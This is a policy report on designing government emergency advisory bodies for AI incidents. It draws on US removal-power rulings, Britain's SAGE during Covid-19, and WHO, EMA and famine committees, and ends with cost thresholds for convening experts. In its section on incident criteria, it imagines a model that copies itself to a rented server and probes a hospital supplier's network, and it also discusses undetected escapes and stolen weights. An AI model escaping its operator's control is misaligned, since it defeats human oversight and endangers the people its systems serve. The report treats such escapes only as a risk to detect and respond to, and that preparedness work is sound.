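Accountability was also central to the ruling that now makes an independent AI agency hard to create in the United States. Since 1935, the law had allowed Congress to set up commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He reasoned that the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will, so that voters know whom to blame.

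The ruling covers only that commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The same would almost certainly apply to members of an AI regulator that licensed models or fined companies.

The president might not be able to dismiss the heads of an agency that only advised. Roberts noted that some offices carry no executive power, and pointed to an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But that case described such powers as helping Congress to legislate, and an emergency adviser would mostly help the executive. According to DLA Piper (2026), the three dissenting justices' list of agencies whose heads the president could now dismiss includes the Chemical Safety Board,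 which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. If the dissenters are right, even the heads of a purely advisory AI body could be dismissed. Compelling companies to hand over evidence would give the body the data it needs to act quickly, but would also bring it closer to executive power and could weaken its claim to protection.

Congress could try to protect an agency in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions, but warns that such rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act. They are poorly suited to an emergency adviser. A president who could dismiss members at will could remove enough of them to stop the body from giving advice in an emergency.

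The Federal Reserve narrowly kept its protection. In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining. She denies them and says he wants to force the central bank to cut interest rates. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. On the same day as the other ruling, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had given her no proper notice or chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the allegations would be sufficient cause to dismiss her.

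Part of the court's reasoning applies closely to an AI adviser. Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could be a pretext for dismissal, the fear of dismissal would weigh on a governor deciding "what to say and how to vote". He also cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that suspicion of political control would hurt a national bank most when the public most needed it to be strong. But the court based the Federal Reserve's protection on its resemblance to the country's first two national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, and an AI agency has no such predecessors. Jones Day (2026) adds that it is unsettled how much executive power even the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection.

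The pressure has continued since the ruling. In October 2026, Trump set up a committee of three of his own officials to consider whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. It is due to hold a closed hearing on 14 December (Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026)). Her lawyers have refused to take part, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made (Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The Justice Department had earlier opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, over the cost of building renovations. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice of successor (WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026)).

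Cook has kept her seat for well over a year, so the legal protection has worked so far. But courts and a senator had to defend it, and they were defending an institution whose troubles can move markets within hours. An attack on a new AI agency would have no comparable consequence to deter politicians. The law may be less of an obstacle outside the United States. The British Parliament could pass an ordinary act giving an AI adviser a fixed term and protection from dismissal, but a later Parliament could remove both the same way.

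## What emergency advisers in health and famine have achieved

A few bodies outside AI exist mainly to give emergency advice, unlike AI safety institutes, scientific panels and central banks, which spend most of their time on other work. The best documented is Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), because a public inquiry questioned many of its scientists about their work during the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO), the European Medicines Agency and the international system that monitors hunger each have a smaller group that does similar work.

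### How SAGE works

SAGE advises COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that coordinates the British government's response to the most serious emergencies. SAGE's web page, *About us*, describes it as having "no standing membership". Between emergencies it consists only of a secretariat in the Government Office for Science, a register of experts and written rules. SAGE is therefore only partly a standing expert body, because the outside scientists are volunteers whom the secretariat invites when it needs them.

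The government first used SAGE for swine flu in 2009. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counts at least ten activations (formal moves from routine to emergency work) before Covid-19. The emergencies included the volcanic ash cloud of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident and a damaged reservoir above a Derbyshire town. Most were short, and SAGE could move quickly. In March 2011, four days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident, the government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, explained by telephone to the British embassy in Tokyo why radiation was no reason to leave the city.

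Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE, but the chief scientific adviser can call a precautionary meeting before COBR has met. One took place in 2024, when bird flu was spreading among American cattle. *Precautionary-SAGE* (2024), the published record of that meeting, states that a precautionary meeting does not necessarily lead to a full one. This makes it easier to meet early, since nobody has to declare an emergency first.

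The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE, and the chief medical officer joins as co-chair in a health emergency. With the secretariat, they choose scientists to suit the questions at each meeting. They are supposed to pick the most appropriate experts rather than those who are easiest to reach.

Participants in the meetings are scientists from universities, industry and government, who debate the evidence. Observers are officials from the departments that will have to act on the advice. They can ask a question or clear up a point, but otherwise they listen and report back. At the last recorded meeting of the pandemic, 30 scientists and 39 observers and officials attended, according to Research Professional News' *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid*. Because observers mostly listen, many departments can hear the discussion first-hand without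 turning it into a negotiation.

After a meeting, the secretariat writes minutes that set out a single agreed view, the chairs approve them, and the secretariat circulates them across government. The chair also explains the advice in person at COBR. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the two chairs often went straight from SAGE to COBR. On those days, delivery added almost nothing to the advice delay.

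The UK government's guidance expects local advisory cells to start work before SAGE, partly because eminent scientists are difficult to assemble quickly. The UK Health Security Agency also runs a separate service in which specialist officials give joint scientific advice in the first hours, before SAGE has met. It covers emergencies in which the public may have been exposed to an unknown chemical, biological agent or source of radiation, but it does not cover AI.

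### SAGE during the pandemic

Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, called a precautionary SAGE meeting for 22 January 2020, 22 days after the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. By 29 January, according to GO-Science, COBR had adopted a reasonable worst-case scenario of more than 800,000 deaths. GO-Science was defending its own record, but nobody disputes that SAGE started early.

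SAGE went on to meet 105 times in just over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. The Inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published her findings in November 2025. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure and needs no fundamental change. But the government had designed SAGE for short emergencies, and the long pandemic exposed several weaknesses.

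Vallance and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, drew up the first list of participants with the secretariat, including people they knew from earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick scientists who were already "known". Leon Danon, an epidemic modeller at Bristol, told the Inquiry that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling sub-group, and that its advice was less robust as a result. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the group on behaviour, said there had been no time to search more widely and that, in practice, only people who could get away from their jobs and families could contribute much.

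The secretariat also invited the wrong person from Wales to the first meeting. It invited the Welsh government's general scientific adviser, who did not attend because health was outside his remit. His colleague Rob Orford, the health adviser, had raised this problem with him in August 2019. Orford first attended SAGE on 11 February, 20 days after the first meeting. A phone call to check the contact list before the emergency would have prevented this.

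The reporting line had become unclear by the time the first national lockdown began on 23 March 2020. In mid-March, ministers had set up new committees called Ministerial Implementation Groups to run parts of the response. Vallance was still presenting advice in Downing Street, but he said it was less clear how it reached the new groups. The government replaced them with a simpler structure in May.

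Scientists also lost time working out what ministers wanted to know. Some questions were too detailed for the available evidence and others were too vague, so the sub-groups had to ask for clarification before starting work. Departments often bypassed SAGE and sent requests straight to its sub-groups. Whitty thought an early clearing house, with senior scientists and policymakers sorting the requests, would have helped.

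More worryingly, scientists guessed at what ministers would accept. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his sub-group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Nobody seems to have told the modellers to leave lockdowns out. An emergency adviser could avoid this by always analysing the most drastic option, such as shutting an AI model down worldwide, whether or not a minister has asked about it.

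Most of the scientists received no pay for this work. GO-Science says universities could claim money to cover the teaching of staff who worked more than a minimum number of hours for SAGE. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the sub-group on how the virus spreads through the environment, said the sums were worth far less than the time scientists gave. Many scientists also received abuse or death threats. Hallett concluded that relying on the goodwill of experts and their employers was neither fair nor sustainable. Devi Sridhar, who served on the equivalent Scottish group, told the Inquiry she did not know whether she would do it again.

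Ministers did not always ask for advice. In July 2020 they announced Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals, without consulting SAGE or Vallance. SAGE's existing advice was that more indoor mixing between households would increase infections.

The first lockdown came 61 days after SAGE first met about Covid-19. The Inquiry concluded from modelling that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Convening the experts early did not ensure an early decision, and people still disagree about how much of the delay was due to their advice and how much to the ministers who received it.

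### Consensus, groupthink and secrecy

Two House of Commons committees had been much harsher in October 2021. In a joint report, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, they called the early decisions on lockdown, and the advice behind them, one of the most important public health failures in British history. They saw "a degree of groupthink" in how ministers and their scientific advisers had agreed for weeks on trying to slow the virus rather than stop it. They also thought SAGE, which had drawn almost entirely on British institutions, had paid too little attention to what East Asian countries were doing.

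GO-Science rejected the charge of groupthink. It argued that scientists are trained to attack one another's assumptions, and that "tell me why I am wrong" had become the modelling group's motto. The debates were probably vigorous, but people who have worked on the same past epidemics, often in the same few departments, can share assumptions that none of them questions.

The committees' criticism and Hallett's praise can be reconciled, because the committees were mainly judging what SAGE's advice led to in February and March 2020, while Hallett was judging how the system performed over two years. A well-run system can still quickly deliver wrong advice if its experts share the same mistake. Hallett herself thought that experts from a wider range of backgrounds might have helped to challenge orthodox thinking.

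SAGE's practice of giving a single agreed view goes back to Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response, in which she asked for "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said that reaching agreement delayed the advice on Covid-19 by "at most two calendar days". Hallett thought agreement was well worth the delay. Two days matter little in a pandemic that lasts two years, but they would be most of the time available to a health minister who had three days to decide whether to disconnect her hospitals.

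Another drawback of presenting an agreed view was that the minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, argued that giving ministers only one view narrows the options they consider. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made the best argument for presenting a single view. He said that if advisers give a prime minister five opinions, the prime minister will ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's judgement.

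Hallett mostly agreed with Van-Tam and warned that recording every variant of opinion would have taken much longer. Her warning applies less to recorded dissent, a published minority view such as the International AI Safety Report allows, because a scientist can write one while the secretariat finishes the minutes. Hallett did, however, want future minutes to state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain, and to offer ministers a menu of options. SAGE sometimes stated its confidence, as in September 2020, when it told ministers with "high confidence" that rising infections would lead to more hospital admissions and deaths. Whitty said the group should have used such labels consistently from the beginning.

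Secrecy did more avoidable damage. Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of their 30 press conferences. During that time the public could not read SAGE's minutes or find out who attended. GO-Science published a first batch of papers on 20 March, most participants' names on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May, 128 days after the first meeting. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, that gave its advice in public.

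The UK government at first followed its usual practice of publishing only after an emergency was over. It later changed course, and had published 684 papers and minutes by the end of April 2021, according to *The Government's Response to the Science and Technology Committee report* (2021). Withholding the minutes had not sped up the advice, because the secretariat had to write them for ministers anyway. But publishing scientists' names exposed them to some of the abuse they received. Whitty supports publishing advice by default but warned that naming advisers could put them or their families at risk.

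Ministers published little of their economic advice, which left the impression that scientists were making the decisions. There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown or of not having one. In an AI emergency, experts might likewise explain clearly how dangerous a model is, while nobody tells the minister how shutting it down would affect the hospitals, banks and companies that use it.

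### What the government changed

The UK government (2026) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations in its reply of 25 March, but it committed to less than she had asked for. She wanted a register of experts that the government would refresh through open calls for applications. GO-Science already had a register and promised to improve it during 2026, but it treats open calls as a longer-term ambition because it might struggle to assess all the applicants. It also pointed out, reasonably, that no register can cover every emergency, so the secretariat will still have to find some experts at short notice.

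Hallett also recommended paying experts whose work for SAGE takes them away from their jobs. GO-Science will write guidance by 2027 on when to compensate universities and companies during long activations. The money could, for example, pay for someone to teach a professor's classes while she advises SAGE. SAGE will still lack a surge roster, because the guidance won't contract experts to be available.

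GO-Science will try to release papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but the government of the day may hold material back if "novel aspects" of an emergency mean that sharing the advice could cause harm. That exception is sensible, since advice about an AI attack might show other criminals how to repeat it. But almost everything about the first serious AI emergency will be novel, so a nervous government could use the exception to withhold nearly all of the advice.

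### Three bodies with narrower jobs

COBR can ask SAGE about anything from floods to nerve agents. The WHO's Emergency Committee mainly advises on whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The WHO's director-general convenes the committee, choosing its members from an existing roster of experts, and makes the decision after hearing their advice.

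The committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, the same day as SAGE, and split roughly in half over whether to declare an emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the members to meet again the next day, but they still could not agree. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency when the only choice was yes or no, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. There were then fewer than 600 confirmed cases. By 30 January there were more than 7,700, and the virus was spreading from person to person in several countries outside China. The committee met again that day and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one.

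An independent panel that reviewed the international response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first meeting. If so, the disagreement delayed the declaration by eight days. The delay may have mattered less than it seems to, because the panel also found that many countries did little throughout February, after the declaration. The split didn't have to cause a delay, since Tedros could have declared an emergency without a majority. He did so over mpox in July 2022, when nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it.

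The European Medicines Agency's Emergency Task Force advises on medicines and vaccines for health emergencies. An EU regulation made it permanent in 2022, after a temporary version had worked on Covid-19. Most of its members come from the agency's committees and from national regulators, and already review medicines in their regular jobs. If a company asks for fast advice on a clinical trial, the task force must give it within 20 days of receiving complete data.

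In the summer of 2022, Europe had too little mpox vaccine. Doctors could make it go further by injecting a fifth of the usual dose into the skin instead of a full dose under it. On 19 August, 27 days after Tedros had declared the emergency, the task force advised that national authorities could do this as a temporary measure. Its main evidence was a trial in about 500 adults, published in 2015. Few emergency advisers have such relevant evidence already available. Even with this trial to rely on, the task force gave its advice ten days after the American regulator had authorised the method.

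The Famine Review Committee is a small group of independent specialists in food, nutrition and mortality. It checks the evidence when analysts believe that a famine is under way or cannot agree on whether one is. It judges the evidence against thresholds that the international hunger-monitoring system set in advance:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished; and
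- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

If there is clear evidence for two of the three, experts can infer the third from other information. Without this rule, anyone who kept researchers out of an area could prevent the committee from finding a famine there.

On 1 August 2024, the committee concluded that there was a famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. Almost six months earlier, on 5 February, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had estimated that a child was dying there every two hours. Fighting and blocked roads had made it very hard to survey the camp, so much of the delay probably came before the committee had anything to review. The finding embarrassed Sudan's government, which rejected it even though the thresholds for famine had been published in advance. The government later suspended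 its participation in the monitoring system.

The thresholds also require a great deal of harm before the committee can use the word "famine". In a camp of 500,000 people, roughly the size of Zamzam, two deaths per 10,000 people per day means 100 deaths a day. The monitoring system can warn of a risk of famine sooner, but these warnings tend to get less attention. If a model escaped, a comparable damage threshold would probably be reached too late for a declaration to help contain the model.

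| | SAGE | WHO committee | EMA task force | Famine Review Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | COBR, or the chief scientific adviser for a precautionary meeting | The WHO director-general calls it | A health emergency, or preparation for one | Analysts suspect a famine or disagree about one |
| **Time to advice** | First met 22 days after the WHO learned of the Wuhan cases | Agreed 8 days after its first meeting | 27 days after the mpox declaration | 178 days after a charity's public warning about Zamzam |
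| **Agreement** | One agreed view, without a formal vote | Members give a view and the director-general decides | The agency's main medicines committee must endorse its advice on trials | Experts apply fixed thresholds, and governments have no vote |
| **Publication** | Minutes after 128 days, later within two weeks | A statement after each meeting | A statement with the advice | A report with the evidence |
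| **Record** | Quick and high-quality, but too narrow at first | Probably late in January 2020 | Useful on a narrow question, but short | Consistent criteria, but late where nobody can collect data |

### What went with speed and what went with trust

The four bodies moved fastest when one named person could call a meeting without asking anyone else. Vallance and Tedros both had that power and used it by 22 January 2020. Established groups also helped. SAGE could draw on two committees that were already running, one on modelling and one on respiratory viruses, and the European task force consisted largely of people who reviewed medicines every week. Groups that were new to each other had to build contacts during the emergency. Medley described the links between SAGE's modellers and its behavioural scientists as "non-existent initially".

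Narrow questions do not seem to have been enough by themselves to produce quick answers. The WHO committee had the narrowest question of the four but took eight days to answer it, because members could give only two answers and the evidence did not clearly support either. A body that can answer "probably, with low confidence" has less reason to wait.

Trust is harder to assess because outsiders rarely measured it. Critics and reviewers most often asked for prompt publication, a clear line between advice and decisions, and a wider choice of experts. The first two take little or no time. Only the choice of experts involved a direct trade-off between speed and trust, because Vallance assembled the group within days by inviting scientists he and his colleagues already knew. A government can largely avoid that trade-off by recruiting widely before an emergency, as Hallett recommended.

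Four cases cannot show that any of these features caused the results. The bodies had different questions, budgets and amounts of evidence, and two of them were dealing with the same virus. Each time in the table is also measured from a different kind of event. We cannot test whether the advice in January 2020 would have been better if the WHO committee had voted or if SAGE had included many foreign scientists. The comparison also covers only well-known bodies that have survived, so it omits any that failed early and disappeared. Particular delays with documented causes, such as the Welsh invitation or the vague questions, provide better evidence.

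### What would be different in an AI emergency

Britain could already use SAGE for an AI emergency. SAGE's rules cover any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and COBR could invite staff from the AI Security Institute as participants. It is less clear that SAGE's record, which comes largely from advising on disease, indicates how well it would perform in an AI emergency.

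SAGE did well in an emergency that gave it several weeks to prepare. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis management manual, calls such a crisis a "rising tide" and gives an outbreak in another country as an example. It calls a crisis that arrives with little or no notice "rapid onset", and its first example is a cyberattack on the health and care system. An AI emergency could be of either kind. If criminals used a frontier model against hospitals, ministers might have to act before SAGE could meet.

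Private companies would also own most of the evidence in an AI emergency. Health and famine advisers have had a similar problem. In January 2020 the WHO depended on what Chinese officials told it, and the famine committee depends on armed groups to let researchers through. But once a virus spreads, its discoverers cannot keep it to themselves. After Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome on 11 January, laboratories elsewhere could design tests, and any hospital with a patient could collect samples. Outsiders can likewise study an open-weight model for themselves, but with a closed model they can see only what it does to them, not its reasoning, its instructions or how many copies are running.

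Advisers in an AI emergency would have fewer past cases to learn from. SAGE's modellers could start from what they knew about SARS, MERS and influenza and adjust as data came in. Officials had also prepared a briefing for SAGE on a new infectious disease, with possible questions and a blank agenda (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Somebody could write an AI version in a few weeks, and it would save time on the first day, but it would have to rely heavily on the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and a handful of company tests, none of which caused mass harm. Past cases can also mislead, as influenza did in 2020, so having few of them may at least make experts less confident that they know what is coming.

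AI researchers also lack an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Epidemiologists disagreed about how quickly the virus was spreading, but they all meant the same thing by the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Famine experts agreed on their thresholds before anyone asked them about Zamzam. But some of the facts that matter most in an AI emergency need no such measure. Experts could agree beforehand to check whether the model is running on computers its operator does not control, whether it has attacked anyone outside the company, and whether the operator has tried and failed to stop it. They could also borrow the famine committee's rule and infer the third from clear evidence of the other two, so that a company could not prevent a finding by refusing to answer one question.

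## Deciding when to call the experts together

Experts can agree in advance to check whether a model is running on computers its operator does not control, but someone still has to tell them to start. This could be a minister, the expert body itself, or an outsider such as a hospital or an AI company. A government could also write a rule that activates the body automatically when a specified, measurable event occurs.

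### Who makes the call

Ministers are the obvious choice to decide when to call the experts together, because they will use the advice and answer to voters for the result. They may also have secret intelligence the experts have not seen. But a minister can't call the experts about an emergency she hasn't heard of, and news of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. She may also hesitate because calling in emergency advisers looks like admitting she has lost control.

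A body that can activate itself doesn't need to wait to be called. One of its staff could read a disclosure like Hugging Face's in the morning and have colleagues on the phone by noon. But specialists may overestimate threats in their own field and convene too often, or they may produce advice nobody in government is ready to hear. A voting rule, such as the 31 votes the EU's panel needs for a qualified alert, keeps one eager member from acting alone, but voting takes time.

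Outsiders are often the first to notice that something is wrong, so letting them request help directly can save the most time. But a company that fears prosecution may not report a problem, and a hospital may call in alarm about ordinary ransomware. Someone has to screen the requests, and that person effectively decides when to activate the expert body.

With an automatic threshold, nobody needs the courage to call the experts together, but it works only if somebody measures the right thing and reports it honestly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies publish quite different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also warn that arguments over where a threshold lies can block action, as has happened in climate negotiations. A threshold written this year may not fit next year's emergency, so it is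 safer as an extra way of calling the experts than as the only one.

### How Britain activates COBR

Britain combines several of these methods for COBR, its emergency committee. Under the UK government's Amber Book of April 2025, the Cabinet Office may hear of an incident from another department, local responders, the media or its own round-the-clock watchkeepers. Some response plans also contain agreed thresholds. The Cabinet Office then assesses how much harm the incident threatens, how many sectors it affects, whether the lead department can cope alone, and how much interest Parliament and the press are showing.

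The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. If an incident crosses an agreed threshold, that leads only to advice to activate it. There is no presumption in favour of activation, but "in cases of doubt it is generally better to do so", even if the government stands COBR down afterwards. This seems sensible, since wasting some officials' time on an unnecessary meeting is better than losing hours that nobody can recover.

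Parts of this procedure would be poorly suited to an AI emergency. Press interest counts towards activation, yet an escaped model may attract none at first. It might also be unclear which department should lead, in which case the Cabinet Office coordinates the response until the Prime Minister's Office chooses one. But one of the guiding thresholds for COBR is a rare or unique event that differs substantially from existing plans, and almost any serious AI emergency would meet it.

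The Cabinet Office decides separately whether to activate SAGE, after consulting the Government Office for Science and the lead department. The chief scientific adviser can call a precautionary meeting without waiting for that decision. The 2024 precautionary meeting on bird flu covered thresholds for further action, so an early meeting can settle what would justify the next step.

### Criteria written for AI incidents

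General procedures like COBR's leave officials to judge what kind of emergency they face, and with AI they may judge wrongly. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that Australia would default to its arrangements for cyber incidents, which it defines as events affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials who treat the case as a cyber incident would call the wrong experts.

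*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight AI-specific criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information or offering help ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard").

1. **Causation:** did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. **Scope:** do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they may for military uses?
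3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the company without permission, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. **Harm:** what kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. **Spread:** does containing the incident require other countries' help?
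7. **Irreversibility:** will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** has the incident revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere?

An incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once, even if it has harmed nobody. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Other incidents escalate mainly when the harm is severe and containing it requires international help. A near miss produces an alert.

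Suppose an American company finds that a model it was testing has copied itself to a rented server in Ireland and is probing the network of a firm that supplies hospitals. Nobody has been harmed. The company's logs show that AI was the cause. No exclusion applies, and the company has lost control of the model, so the incident escalates at the third question.

If the company had stopped the model before the copy left its systems, the same criteria would probably lead to an alert, because other companies might share the weakness. But if the company had noticed nothing and the hospital supplier had seen only strange traffic, the incident would probably fail the first question and be discarded, because there would be no evidence that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged ricin plot in India partly for this reason.

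The undetected escape is the most dangerous of these versions, because the developer doesn't know the model is loose. A national expert body should therefore call its experts without waiting to learn the cause, and have them find it out. It could also drop the questions about other countries, which matter for international coordination but not for deciding whether one government needs advice.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The team that wrote the criteria also judged the results, and there was no independent list of right answers, so the trial is weak evidence of how often the criteria would be correct. The team's analysis of how thresholds miss incidents is more useful. Some laws apply only after harm is confirmed. On the team's reading, stolen model weights are not a critical incident under California's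 law until someone is hurt or property is damaged.

Assessing incidents one at a time can also miss harm that is spread across many of them. Users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode, and rating the severity of each image separately would not have shown how large the harm was. Similarly, small break-ins at twenty hospitals could each fall below a threshold even if criminals had used one model to find the flaw they exploited in all of them. The pattern question is meant to catch such cases, but only someone who receives all twenty reports can answer it.

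More exact thresholds help only if they suit the purpose. The EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms include measurable tests, such as whether a disruption lasts more than 24 hours. That test is reasonable for deciding which failures a bank must report, but an emergency body that waited for it would not meet until at least a day after the disruption began.

### AI in China's emergency plan

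China's national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI only briefly. It replaced a 2005 plan, according to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) lists AI security among many things for officials to monitor, along with earthquakes, epidemics and unusual financial movements.

China's national emergency plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events, and names no AI incident under any of them. It counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents, so an AI attack on hospitals would probably go to the Cyberspace Administration, which coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents. Open Forum goes further than the plan supports when it calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis and says the plan treats AI security as a potential national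 disaster.

China's Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) grades most emergencies as ordinary, relatively major, major or especially major, according to how much they harm society and how far the harm extends. China also has four colours of warning, from blue up to red, and four levels of national response. Plans for particular kinds of emergency set the exact conditions for each response level.

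An escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone might get a low grade on this scale. But local officials must immediately report any event that could grow into a major one, whatever its present grade. Under the plan, governments should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, which is close to the British advice to activate when in doubt. In the Zhengzhou Daily text, the officials who command the response decide when to call experts, and they appoint the expert group from a pool of specialists they keep.

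More detailed guidelines on generative AI emergencies followed in September 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend what companies offering AI services should do before, during and after an emergency.

### When a call is worth its cost

Neither criteria nor severity grades settle how sure anyone needs to be before calling the experts. A simple cost calculation can. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that early advice would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of a false call. Without a call, the government can expect to lose *p* × *L* that advice would have saved. With one, it spends *C*. It should therefore call the experts when

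p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Suppose a false call costs £0.5 million, mostly in experts' and officials' time, and early advice in a real emergency would avert £200 million of damage. Then the threshold is 0.5/200, or 0.25%. The government should call the experts if there is more than a 1 in 400 chance that the emergency is real. (Counting the £0.5 million as wasted only when the alarm is false changes the threshold to 0.249%.)

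Both amounts are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. *L* counts only the damage that early advice would prevent. If ministers would ignore the advice nine times out of ten, *L* falls to £20 million and the threshold rises to 2.5%. If the advice would come too late to help, *L* is zero and calling the experts together is not justified at any probability. It therefore makes sense to call a fast body on weaker evidence than a slow one. *C* can also be much larger than the cost of a meeting. If news of the meeting led hospitals to disconnect systems needlessly, at a cost of £10 million, the threshold would be 5%.

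Nobody will know *p* precisely in the first hour of an emergency. The person on duty can still use the rule, because they only have to judge whether *p* is plausibly above 1 in 400, and it usually would be for a credible report of an escaped model.

### Why most calls will be false

A low threshold means many false alarms, even with good screening. Suppose that 1 alert in 100 is real, and that screening catches 95% of the real ones but wrongly passes 10% of the others. Out of 2,000 alerts:

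| | Real | False | Total | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Passed by screening | 19 | 198 | 217 | about 9% |
| Rejected by screening | 1 | 1,782 | 1,783 | about 0.06% |

Only about 9% of activations respond to real emergencies, because false alerts are so common that the 10% that get through screening far outnumber the real cases. Catching every real emergency would barely change this figure, but letting through only 2% of false alerts would raise it to about 32%.

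These activations are still well worth making under the cost rule. A 9% chance of averting a £200 million loss is worth about £17.5 million, or 35 times the cost of the call. Ignoring the rejected alerts is also justified under the rule, even though one of them is real, because calling the experts for all 1,783 would cost nearly £900 million to avert one £200 million loss.

The result depends on how common real emergencies are among alerts, which nobody knows for AI. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, an alert that passed the same screening would have a 0.1% chance of being real, and calling the experts would no longer be worthwhile.

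### Watch, convene, full emergency

A government can spend less on false alarms by activating the body in steps. The costs below are again assumptions. The last column divides each cost by the £200 million that early advice could avert, assuming the step leads to that advice.

| Step | What happens | Who could start it | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Two experts on duty check the evidence and phone the company | The experts themselves, or any credible outsider | £10,000 | 0.005% |
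| Convene | Six specialists meet and brief officials | The head of the body, or an agreed threshold | £50,000 | 0.025% |
| Full emergency | The whole body and its surge roster work in shifts | Ministers | £500,000 | 0.25% |

Going straight to a full emergency for all 217 alerts that passed screening would cost about £108 million. If the watch instead cleared 160 of the 198 false alarms and the specialists cleared another 30, only 27 alerts would lead to a full emergency, 19 of them real, and the three steps together would cost about £19 million.

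The steps save £90 million, about 2% of the £3.8 billion that early advice would avert in the 19 real emergencies. They stop paying for themselves if they lose more than that share by dismissing a real emergency or delaying the advice. Dismissing one of the 19 would cost £200 million. Strong evidence should therefore allow the body to skip steps, and an alert that the experts clear should stay on a list for another look.

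Acting in steps also makes it affordable to look at weaker signals. Watching all 1,783 rejected alerts would cost about £18 million, which is worthwhile if doing so has at least a 9% chance of identifying the real one among them.

Different people can start different steps, so one person doesn't have to make the decision in every case. Ministers decide whether to start the full emergency, which disrupts other government work and alarms the public, but two experts can check the evidence without waiting for them. If no minister answers the phone within, say, an hour, the head of the body could start the full emergency provisionally.

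### False alarms and tired experts

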